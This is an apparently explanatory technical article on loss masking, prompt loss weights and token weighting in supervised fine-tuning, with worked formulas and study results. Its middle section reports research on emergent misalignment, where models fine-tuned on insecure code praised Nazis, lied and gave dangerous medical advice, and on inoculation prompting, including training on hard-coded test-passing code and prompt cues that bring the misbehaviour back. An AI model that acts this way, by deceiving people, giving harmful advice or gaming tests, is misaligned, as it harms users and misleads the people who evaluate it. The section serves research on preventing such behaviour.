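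These are anecdotes, and the measured effect on ordinary benchmarks is modest. Masking user turns raised SmolLM3's scores by a few points at most on most tests. The largest gain was on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit constraints, and Hugging Face suggests that the masked model was less likely to repeat the prompt. Marks was thinking mainly of research and would be mildly surprised if the mistake often caused strange behaviour in commercial models. It is more serious in an experiment on how a narrow behaviour generalises, because the model has also been trained on a second behaviour that the researcher did not intend.

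Developers can easily make this mistake without knowing it. If a dataset stores each conversation as a list of messages, TRL's trainer counts every token by default, and the developer has to switch on a setting to count only the assistant's. That setting needs a template with markers around the assistant's text, which TRL adds automatically for well-known model families. If the dataset instead stores the conversation as a prompt and a completion, the trainer counts only the completion. Raschka advises against finding the assistant's turns by searching for the word "assistant", because the word can also occur inside a message.

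When a conversation contains several replies, the developer has to choose which to count. Thinking Machines counts only the last by default. Counting both replies in the rodent conversation raises the number of scored tokens from 32 to 47. Marks considers it equally acceptable to use one training example in which both replies count or two examples, one that ends after the first reply and one in which only the second reply counts. With causal attention, each reply is conditioned on the same earlier text in both arrangements, so the summed loss and its gradient are identical. The single example takes less compute because the model processes the first exchange only once.

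Counting only the last reply makes sense when the earlier ones are there for context and aren't good enough to imitate. For example, *FaithEyes* (2026) trains models to write code that processes an image before they answer a question about it. Some of its training examples contain a deliberately wrong first attempt followed by a correct one. The mask covers the wrong attempt, even though it has the form of a model's own output, so that the model learns to recover from errors without learning to make them. A developer may therefore start with the rule about what the model will have to write, and then also mask text that the model could write but shouldn't.

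### Reasoning traces

Reasoning tokens usually count in the loss, like the rest of the reply. NVIDIA's code has an option to mask them, but this trains the model to answer from reasoning supplied in the training data without training it to write its own.

Conversations with several turns are harder, because many chat templates delete the reasoning from earlier replies when the user sends a new message. This keeps the text short, but no single training sequence can then match the context the model has in use for every reply. The model writes its first answer with the reasoning for that answer in context, but that reasoning is gone by the time it writes the second. If a developer deletes the old reasoning and still counts every reply in the loss, the model learns to give its first answer without reasoning. If the developer keeps the old reasoning, the model learns to write its second answer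 using text that will be missing in use.

NVIDIA avoids both problems for Nemotron 3 Nano by making a separate training sequence at each user turn and dropping the reasoning from previous turns. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* describes a simpler method, which keeps one sequence, removes all reasoning except the last and computes the loss only on the final reply. However, the model then doesn't train directly on the earlier replies. Hugging Face kept the reasoning in every turn of SmolLM3's training data and wrote its own template to do so. This matches how the model is used only if the application also keeps the old reasoning.

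### Tool outputs and agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools. It writes a search query or a piece of code, another program runs it, and the result goes into the text before the model continues. A transcript therefore mixes the model's tokens with tokens from its environment. *What Broke & Why* gives a mask of 1 to the model's thoughts, tool calls and final answer, and a mask of 0 to tool results and retrieved passages. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) likewise uses a mask $m_t$ in its loss that is 1 only for the assistant's tokens. No tool runs during its SFT stage, because the dataset already contains the recorded results.

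If tool outputs counted towards the loss, the model would learn to predict what a tool returns. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematical problems with a code interpreter, masks the outputs so that the model doesn't memorise them. The model doesn't need to predict these outputs because the interpreter will return the right number. A model that has learned to imitate interpreter outputs may also write a plausible result itself instead of waiting for the real one.

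*ACC* (2026) argues that a model trained with this standard mask never learns to combine evidence scattered over many turns. A token in a tool result receives a gradient only indirectly, through later tokens that count toward the loss, and at every turn but the last, the loss covers only the next thought and tool call. "Never" is too strong, because the loss on the final answer depends on everything the tools returned. But the final answer may be a small part of a long transcript, and if most tool calls depend only on the latest result, most of the training signal does too.

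The same mask appears in reinforcement learning for agents, where it follows from the mathematics. Let $a_k$ be the text that the model writes at step $k$, $o_k$ the tool's result and $h_k$ everything before that step. The probability of a whole transcript is

$$p_\theta(\text{transcript}) = \prod_k \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)\, P_{\text{env}}(o_k \mid h_k, a_k).$$

Policy-gradient methods multiply the gradient of the logarithm of this probability by the reward. The environment's terms don't depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero:

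$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{transcript}) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k).$$

Training can change which results a tool returns only by changing the model's calls to it. In SFT, a developer who wanted the model to simulate a tool could reasonably include the tool's outputs in the loss. In reinforcement learning, including them gives the wrong gradient for the reward. Whenever a search led to a correct answer, the update would raise the model's probability of writing the page that the search engine had returned.

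Building this mask takes some care. A program has to turn the model's tokens into text to check for a tool call, and turning that text back into tokens doesn't always restore the original ones, because different token sequences can spell the same string. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that the update may then apply to tokens the model never produced. It avoids this by keeping the sampled tokens in a running list, appending the tool's tokens as they arrive and recording the mask at the same time.

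This method requires that adding a tool result doesn't alter the text before it. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families, and only Alibaba's Qwen3 failed. According to Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call, then removes it once a tool result follows. The same fault can spoil an SFT mask if the code locates each reply by formatting the conversation up to that point and counting tokens. NVIDIA's code compares each partial version with the full one and raises an error if they differ.

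Some agents rewrite their own history, for instance by replacing dozens of old turns with a summary when the text gets too long. The model then continues from a context that it never produced as a single sequence. Hugging Face works around this by treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt, with a mask of 0. An agent may therefore generate tens of thousands of tokens but learn from only the last few hundred.

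### Packed and truncated sequences

Conversations differ in length, and padding the short ones wastes computation, so many developers pack several conversations into one long sequence (4,096 tokens in NVIDIA's recipe). They must join the masks at the same boundaries as the tokens, including any separators.

Even with a correct loss mask, a reply in the second of two packed conversations can draw on the first unless the attention mask blocks it, and the model then learns to answer in the presence of unrelated text. NVIDIA stores the starting position of each conversation so that attention between them can be blocked. The loss mask does keep the model from being trained to predict the start of one conversation from the end of another, which would be meaningless. The last token of one conversation has the first token of the next as its label, but that first token belongs to a system or user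 message and so has a mask of 0.

Packing also changes how many examples go into each update. In Hugging Face's experiments with SmolLM3, it made training three to five times faster and put up to 33 times as many tokens into each step, so one pass through the data took fewer steps. With the same nominal batch size of 128, some benchmark scores, including IFEval, fell noticeably. Hugging Face recommends packing for large datasets and suggests turning it off for small ones.

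Truncation can remove response tokens that should count toward the loss. TRL cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the beginning. A conversation with a 1,000-token prompt would keep at most 24 tokens of its response and would usually lose its end-of-turn token. If the prompt alone fills the limit, no tokens count, and the example's average loss is zero divided by zero, which some implementations return as an undefined value.

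### Averaging over tokens or over examples

Once the mask has settled which tokens count, the code has to average their losses. Take a batch of two responses, one of 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and one of 990 tokens with a mean loss of 0.5. Averaging over tokens gives

$$\frac{10 \times 2.0 + 990 \times 0.5}{1{,}000} = 0.515,$$

while averaging each response first and then taking the mean of the two gives

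$$\frac{2.0 + 0.5}{2} = 1.25.$$

The short response gets 1% of the weight in the first calculation and 50% in the second, where each of its tokens counts 99 times as much as a token of the long response.

The choice also changes what the model learns in the limit. Suppose again that half the demonstrators answer "Paris." and half answer "The capital of France is Paris." Counting punctuation and the end marker, these answers have three and eight tokens. With token averaging, the optimum gives each answer probability 0.5, as before. With example averaging, each token of the short answer has weight 1/3 and each token of the long one has weight 1/8. At the first token, the optimal probability of "Paris" is therefore

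$$\frac{0.5 \times \tfrac13}{0.5 \times \tfrac13 + 0.5 \times \tfrac18} = \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.73.$$

The model would give the short answer 73% of the time, although only half the demonstrators did. Example averaging therefore no longer reproduces the demonstrators' distribution and favours short answers wherever the same prompt has both short and long ones.

NVIDIA's recipe averages the loss over tokens by default. It also describes an alternative that sums the token losses and divides by the number of sequences. With this method, tokens in the same batch still have equal weight, but a batch with longer responses has a larger loss and gradient. With token averaging, a dataset's influence depends on its length in tokens. In one mixture for SmolLM3, a set of long reasoning examples made up about 1% of the examples but 11% of the tokens, so Hugging Face advises balancing data by tokens.

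The denominator also affects the reported loss. In the "Paris" example, the average loss per token is 0.34 with the prompt masked and 1.46 without a mask, for the same model and text. Raschka therefore prefers to compare masking schemes by the quality of the trained models' responses to held-out prompts.

For some time, widely used training code mixed up the two kinds of average when it used gradient accumulation. This technique splits a batch that is too big for memory into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then makes a single update. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once, but the code averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. With the two responses above in separate micro-batches, it would compute 1.25 where the full batch gives 0.515. The error disappears when every micro-batch has the same number of counted tokens,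 as in pretraining on fixed-length sequences, but SFT responses vary widely in length.

In October 2024 the developers of the fine-tuning library Unsloth drew wide attention to the problem, and Hugging Face corrected its trainer the same month. The fix is to count the scored tokens in the whole accumulated batch and divide each micro-batch's summed loss by that number. The trainer now passes this count to any custom loss function.

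## What the prompt does when its tokens carry no loss

Masking takes the prompt out of the loss, but the model still predicts every response token from it. If $D$ is the developer's set of prompts, SFT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

This fixes the optimum on prompts like those in $D$, while behaviour on all other prompts depends on how the model generalises. A developer could keep every response in a dataset, rewrite the prompts, and still train on the same tokens that carry loss. Several recent experiments did this and produced very different models.

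### The same insecure code under a different request

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests whose answers contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

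A control dataset kept the insecure code, but the user now asked for it and gave an educational reason, in varied wordings. Models trained on this version showed no emergent misalignment in the original tests. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the version without the explanation. A well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a class, so these examples put less pressure on the model to change how it behaves elsewhere.

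Later tests found misalignment in the control models too. When Tan and colleagues added the system message "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning gave none. Dubiński and colleagues also found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the educational training when the test questions contained cues from the training requests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Dickson's study of open models, in which the educational version was more misaligned than the model without fine-tuning but less misaligned than the version trained without the educational explanation. The paper concludes that the two fine-tuned versions differ in degree.

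The main effect doesn't appear in every model either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but found it on both random seeds in only two of twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. If a model stays well behaved after training on unexplained insecure code, the educational control reveals little about the prompt's effect.

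### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting uses the control as a training technique. The developer adds to the training prompts an instruction that asks for the trait the model shouldn't acquire, leaves the responses unchanged, and removes the instruction at test time.

Tan and colleagues' simplest test used short mathematical problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 examples for one epoch. They computed the loss only on the responses, so any effect of the system message had to come from masked tokens. The table shows the share of test responses with exactly one of the two traits, first under a plain helpful-assistant message and then with "Be concise." added.

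| System message in training | English capitals, plain | Lower-case Spanish, plain | English capitals, concise | Lower-case Spanish, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Without inoculation, the model learned both to answer in Spanish and to write in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals, the model almost always answered in normally capitalized Spanish, although no training response was written that way. Asking for Spanish instead separated the two traits less cleanly. In a similar experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers that were half Spanish and half French. With no added message, the fine-tuned model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish training examples included the message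 "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French.

The message "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code without the message. The message's content mattered, because a placebo about writing code for users, worded much like an effective message but with no mention of errors, gave no protection.

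Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, arrived at the same idea independently and tested it in four settings. In one, they trained Qwen-2-7B on code that passed the visible test case by hard-coding its answer, using prompts with requests for code that should "only work on the provided test case". With two of the four prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training solution was hard-coded. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, did much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts doesn't by itself explain the result. The method is sensitive to wording, though. In a setting about flattery, one instruction was to behave as though the user's answer were right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made it far less effective.

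### Why it works, and where it leaks

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. The logit gradient shows how this could happen. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has probability 0.01 after a neutral prompt and 0.9 after an instruction to speak Spanish. The gradient on its logit is then −0.99 without the instruction and −0.1 with it. The instruction removes most of the push towards Spanish but leaves the push towards capitals.

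An experiment with invented associations supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught the model to speak German when the system message was "You are Alice." and Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it on German responses alone. When they used a helpful-assistant message in this second stage, the model began to speak German as Bob too. When they used "You are Alice.", it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. If they skipped the first stage, training with "You are Alice." did not keep the model from speaking German as Bob, since the name had no connection with German.

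Evidence on real traits is more mixed. In four cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it inoculated. In a fifth, the hard-coding experiment with Qwen-2-7B, no instruction produced any cheating before training, yet inoculation still worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise found that its prompts for emergent misalignment often failed to elicit the trait before training, perhaps because the model refused. These failures don't rule out the gradient account, because a prompt can make the training response a thousand times more probable and still leave it too rare to appear in a few hundred samples.

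The model may also learn the trait but tie it to the prompt, which is compatible with the first explanation. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave on request after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that both the inoculation prompt and harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning, could bring back emergent misalignment. Training on responses sampled from the model being trained and adding reasoning to the training data each reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

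Ordinary differences between prompts can have the same effect without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful chat responses. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. Adding a system message to format the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. With the same system message, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code. In another dataset, a fifth of the recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all of those were for fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

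So a masked prompt affects both what the model learns and when the model shows it, but the data may not show which feature of the prompt matters. If every bad response follows one system message, the cue could be the message's meaning, wording or form. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that recover most of the suppressed behaviour are those whose internal representations are closest to that of the inoculation context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the cue, but prompts without it could still bring out the behaviour it was meant to contain. Negating the training instruction, or replacing the invented word with English synonyms, often did so too.

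One remedy is to include examples that separate the candidate cues. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only for examples that contain the unwanted trait and gives the clean examples other system messages, including neutral ones, unrelated statements, and negations of the inoculation prompt. A model that responded to form alone would fit the clean examples badly, and the paper reports that this design narrows the set of triggers.

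### Giving the prompt some weight

Although SFT puts no loss on the prompt, it can change how well the model predicts one. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, found that training prompts became less probable after ordinary SFT, while the probability of the responses stayed about the same in Llama and Gemma models. This needn't matter, since the user writes the prompt. But they suspect that a model that predicts instructions poorly may also understand them poorly, which would be a reason to give the prompt some loss:

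$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_p \sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda_r \sum_{t \in \text{response}} \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}).$$

Ordinary SFT sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. Shi and colleagues set both to 1 and call the method instruction modelling. Huerta-Enochian and Ko vary only $\lambda_p$, which they call the "prompt loss weight". Chatterjee and colleagues vary both and call the method weighted instruction tuning.

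The standard objection is that the model has a limited capacity to learn and would spend some of it on imitating users. How much depends on the lengths involved. If a dataset has $R$ response tokens for every prompt token, the prompt's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{\lambda_p}{\lambda_p + R\,\lambda_r}.$$

The prompt gets only 11% of the total even at full weight when $R = 8$, but it gets the same share at a weight of just 0.01 when $R = 0.08$.

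### The quadratic relation for short responses

Huerta-Enochian and Ko fine-tuned the first two generations of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with ten prompt weights on three datasets and tested each model on thirteen benchmarks. Two of the datasets were versions of Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with model-written answers, with $R$ of 3.27 and 7.83. There they found no significant relation between prompt weight and performance. The third, with $R = 0.08$, gave a significant curve. If $w = \lambda_p^{0.301}$, a transformation that spreads out the small weights, the fitted score is

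$$-4.284\,(w - 0.652)^2 + 0.781,$$

which peaks at $w = 0.652$, or $\lambda_p \approx 0.24$. At that weight the prompts carry three-quarters of the total, so this is no light touch.

The average combines two patterns. Scores on several multiple-choice and short-answer tests peaked at weights between 0.01 and 0.1, but varied by less than two percentage points over the whole range. On two tests of longer writing, scores kept rising until the weight was near 1, gaining about twenty points in total.

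Huerta-Enochian and Ko attribute the benefit to two kinds of regularisation. Small prompt weights kept the parameters closer to those of the pretrained model. Larger ones reduced memorisation. The models reproduced most of the training responses at weights up to about 0.1 and fewer at higher weights. Short responses are easy to memorise because they contain so few tokens, and the prompt gives the model something else to fit. The loss fluctuated more at small non-zero weights than at zero, which contradicts the usual explanation that a small prompt weight steadies training. Prompt weighting scored higher than weight decay, dropout and two other regularisers on an aggregate that rescales each benchmark to the same range, but it was no better than the best of them on a simple average. The experiments used only one random seed per setting.

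The way the short dataset was built may also explain the twenty-point gain. It was made by reversing examples with long responses, so each prompt contained an AI model's answer and each response was the question that had led to it. Loss on these prompts therefore trained the model to write AI answers, which is what the tests of longer writing measure. A dataset with long prompts written by users, or with long documents to classify, might not show the same gain.

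### Instruction modelling

Shi and colleagues used datasets with more natural prompts. They trained Llama 2 7B on seven of them and compared instruction modelling with ordinary SFT on 18 conventional language tasks and three tests of open-ended writing. The table shows some of the results, with win rates on AlpacaEval 1.0, where a judge model compares each answer with an older OpenAI model's answer.

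| Training data | Examples | Win rate, SFT | Win rate, instruction modelling | Task average, SFT | Task average, instruction modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 4.42 | 9.78 | 47.18 | 47.84 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 5.12 | 10.10 | 48.21 | 48.70 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 21.54 | 30.77 | 45.54 | 48.00 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.06 | 32.94 | 48.79 | 49.60 |

The largest relative gains were win rates that doubled from a low base of around 5%. Llama 2 scored 49.32 on the conventional tasks before any fine-tuning, and only one of the seven instruction-modelling runs, the one on LIMA, exceeded that. Most of the improvement on those tasks therefore comes from losing less of the base model's performance during fine-tuning.

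The gains were largest where prompts were long and responses short. Among subsets of one large dataset, all with about ten prompt tokens per response token, the gains were larger when there were fewer examples. Both patterns fit the idea that loss on the prompt reduces overfitting. With LIMA, instruction modelling gave a higher loss on the training responses (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on responses from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). A KL penalty that kept the model near its starting point preserved the conventional task scores equally well, but left the model almost unable to follow instructions. Loss on the prompt is less restrictive because it doesn't directly penalize changes in the model's responses.

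### Weighting prompt and response separately

Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, using five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca with 52,000 examples, and 150,000 examples from Tülu-v2, a mixture of public sources. Each weight could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which gave 35 usable settings and, across the models and datasets, 525 trained models. They averaged scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and conversation.

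Ordinary SFT was not the best setting for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by an average of 6.55%, or about 6.8% after correcting an arithmetic error for one model. The median gain was 2.6%. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B trained on Alpaca, whose score rose from 53.24 to 64.02 with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a response weight of 0.4.

These figures overstate what a developer could expect, because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best weights using the same benchmarks on which they report the gain. If all 35 settings were equally good and only noise separated them, ordinary SFT would still have a 65% chance of winning none of the 15 comparisons. Chatterjee and colleagues also take it as strong evidence against masking that a non-zero prompt weight was best in 43 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. But 30 of the 35 settings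 have a non-zero prompt weight, so chance alone would produce about 64. A prompt weight of zero was best in the other 32, about three times as many as expected by chance, which if anything favours masking. Noise can't easily explain a gain as large as Mistral's, but without repeated runs it is hard to tell which of the smaller gains are real.

Chatterjee and colleagues then trained all 525 models with DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs. The best loss weights after DPO beat ordinary SFT followed by DPO by 8.01% on average, but those weights were again chosen after seeing the results. The weights that had been best before DPO gave a gain of 2.44%, which is a fairer estimate of what carries over, although they were chosen and tested on the same benchmarks.

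Training on prompts alone, with no loss on responses, also improved the Tülu-v2 models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, the one that depends most on writing good answers. With the smaller datasets, the improvement was mostly limited to following explicit instructions.

### When prompt loss is worth trying

The ratio of response length to prompt length, $R$, explains much of the disagreement. Huerta-Enochian and Ko saw a clear effect at $R = 0.08$ and none at 3.27 or 7.83. Shi and colleagues saw larger gains on a scientific dataset with $R$ of about 0.04 than on Tülu-v2, where it is about 2. Dataset size seems to matter less than length. LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, but many come from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, where answers tend to be long, and instruction modelling on it didn't raise the win rate. SmolLM3's scores improved when Hugging Face masked user turns, which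 is further evidence that prompt loss isn't a good default for a general chat model.

Chatterjee and colleagues' results fit this pattern poorly. Some of their biggest gains came from cleaned Alpaca, while Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no relation on a closely related version. Chatterjee and colleagues also report that the best prompt weight rises with $R$, the opposite of what the other two studies found. But that correlation comes from three datasets, and its value of 0.5 is the weakest positive rank correlation possible with three distinct points. Differences in models, the added freedom to lower the response weight, and choosing the best settings after seeing the results could all contribute to the disagreement.

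A developer with short responses and few examples has good reason to try prompt weights of around 0.1 to 0.3 and choose between them on held-out tasks. None of the three studies used models above 13 billion parameters or trained on long reasoning traces or agent transcripts. Prompt loss probably has little effect with long reasoning traces, because a 100-token prompt at full weight makes up only about 1% of the total weight when the trace has 10,000 tokens. Agent transcripts, however, can contain far more text from tools and documents than from the model. Some loss on that text might reduce overfitting, but it would also train the model to write tool results itself.

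## Changing the weight or target of each response token

A loss mask gives a token a weight of 0 or 1. In ordinary SFT every response token gets the 1, however probable the model already finds it. A developer can instead choose a weight $w_t$ for each token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The weight multiplies the token's gradient on every logit, so a weight of 0.5 halves the gradient. It can depend on the token's position, on its current probability, or on how much that probability has changed since training began. Researchers have proposed many such rules since 2025. Most reduce the influence of improbable tokens, which otherwise dominate the SFT update.

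### The target that a loss implies

Xie and colleagues put these rules into a common form by asking what target each one pulls the model towards. Write $p_v$ for the model's probability of token $v$. Cross-entropy towards a fixed target $Q$ has the logit gradient $p_v - Q_v$, and SFT is the case where $Q$ is one-hot. Any other differentiable token loss also has some logit gradient $g_v$, and setting the two equal gives

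$$Q_v = p_v - g_v.$$

Cross-entropy towards this $Q$ produces the same update as the original loss. For the weighted loss, $g_v = w\,(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t])$, so

$$Q_v = w\,\mathbf{1}[v = y_t] + (1 - w)\,p_v.$$

A weight between 0 and 1 therefore makes the target a mixture of the one-hot target and the model's current distribution. At a weight of 0, which masks the token, the target is the model's current distribution.

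Many variants of SFT fit a slightly more general form,

$$Q = \gamma \times \text{one-hot} + (1 - \gamma) \times r,$$

where $\gamma$ is the trust placed in the observed token and $r$ is a distribution that receives the rest. Label smoothing takes $r$ to be uniform over the vocabulary. Anchoring adds a penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ to the SFT loss, which makes $r$ the reference model's distribution and $\gamma = 1/(1+\lambda)$, apart from an overall factor that only changes the step size.

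In the four-token example, the model began with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows the current target under each loss once training has raised the probability of "Paris" to 0.80, with the starting model as the reference.

| | Paris | The | It | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Plain SFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
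| Weight equal to current probability | 0.96 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Anchoring, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Xie and colleagues consider the target more fundamental than the loss, but the target can move during training. If the model keeps training on this one demonstration, label smoothing stops at 0.925 and anchoring at 0.90. Probability weighting currently has a target of 0.96, but when the model reaches 0.96 the target is 0.998, and it keeps rising towards 1. For a loss like this, $Q$ gives the direction of the next step but little information about where training ends.

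$Q$ also need not be a probability distribution. Its entries sum to one for any loss that depends on the logits only through the probabilities, but individual entries can be negative or greater than 1. A weight above 1 gives the observed token a target above 1 and every other token a negative target. A negative weight can give the observed token a target below zero, which the model's probability can approach but never reach.

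### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

The best-known probability weighting is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived from an argument that SFT is a policy-gradient method with a badly scaled reward. Its loss multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

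The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that the code treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the loss would be $-p \log p$, which falls as $p$ approaches zero, and training would lower the probability of every demonstrated token whose probability is below $1/e$, or about 0.37.

With the stop-gradient in place, the logit gradient on the observed token changes from $-(1-p)$ to $-p(1-p)$.

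| Probability of observed token | Gradient, SFT | Gradient, DFT | Target implied by DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.0099 | 0.0199 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.09 | 0.99 |

In SFT, the training signal is strongest for the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In DFT, it is strongest for tokens with a probability of 0.5 and almost zero for those with a probability of 0.01.

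Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public mathematics dataset. They tested each model on five mathematical benchmarks and averaged accuracy over 16 sampled answers per question.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
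| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT lowered scores on some harder tests where DFT did not. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.88 before fine-tuning, 12.63 after SFT and 27.08 after DFT. DFT also did better when the training data came from the model itself. Wu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. After training on these answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 23.97 with plain SFT and 35.43 with DFT.

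The theory behind DFT concerns whole responses, which suggests weighting each demonstration by its total probability. Wu and colleagues tried this and scored 15.75, slightly below the untrained model. The product of hundreds of token probabilities is so small that the gradient nearly vanishes. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities reached only 17.21. DFT's gain therefore depends on weighting each token separately, which Wu and colleagues did for numerical stability.

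Part of the gain may also come from sampling at a temperature of 1.0 in the tests, where a model that spreads its probability widely often picks a bad token. Zucchet and Linderman showed that an imperfect copy of the demonstrators tends to be too uncertain, and DFT makes a model more certain. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, tested models on the same five benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 33.72 before fine-tuning, 33.86 after SFT and 35.93 after DFT. DFT's lead over SFT was 2 points, compared with 13.5 in the original experiment. Hu and colleagues also trained on a tenth as much data with a lower learning rate, so the sampling settings may not explain the whole difference.

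### How much the model already knows

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place SFT and DFT in one family of losses:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this loss becomes $-\log p$, the SFT loss. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1 - p$, which has the same gradient as DFT because $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$. The gradient with respect to the observed token's logit is $-p^\alpha(1-p)$, which is largest in magnitude at $p = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$. This peak is at 0 for SFT, 0.5 for DFT and 0.91 for $\alpha = 10$, so a larger $\alpha$ concentrates training on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

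Li and colleagues found that the best loss depended on the domain. They compared mathematics, medical questions and puzzles that show a word as large letters drawn with keyboard characters. They expected pretraining not to cover the puzzles. They used the average probability a model gave to the training responses before fine-tuning as a rough measure of what it already knew.

| Domain | Average probability beforehand | Model | Before training | $-\log p$ | $-p$ |
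|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Letter puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The puzzle result is expected from the gradient. When a token's probability is 0.01, the gradient of $-p$ is one hundredth of the gradient of $-\log p$, so a model trained with $-p$ hardly starts to learn. Wu and colleagues had found a milder version of this failure on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions from real users. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

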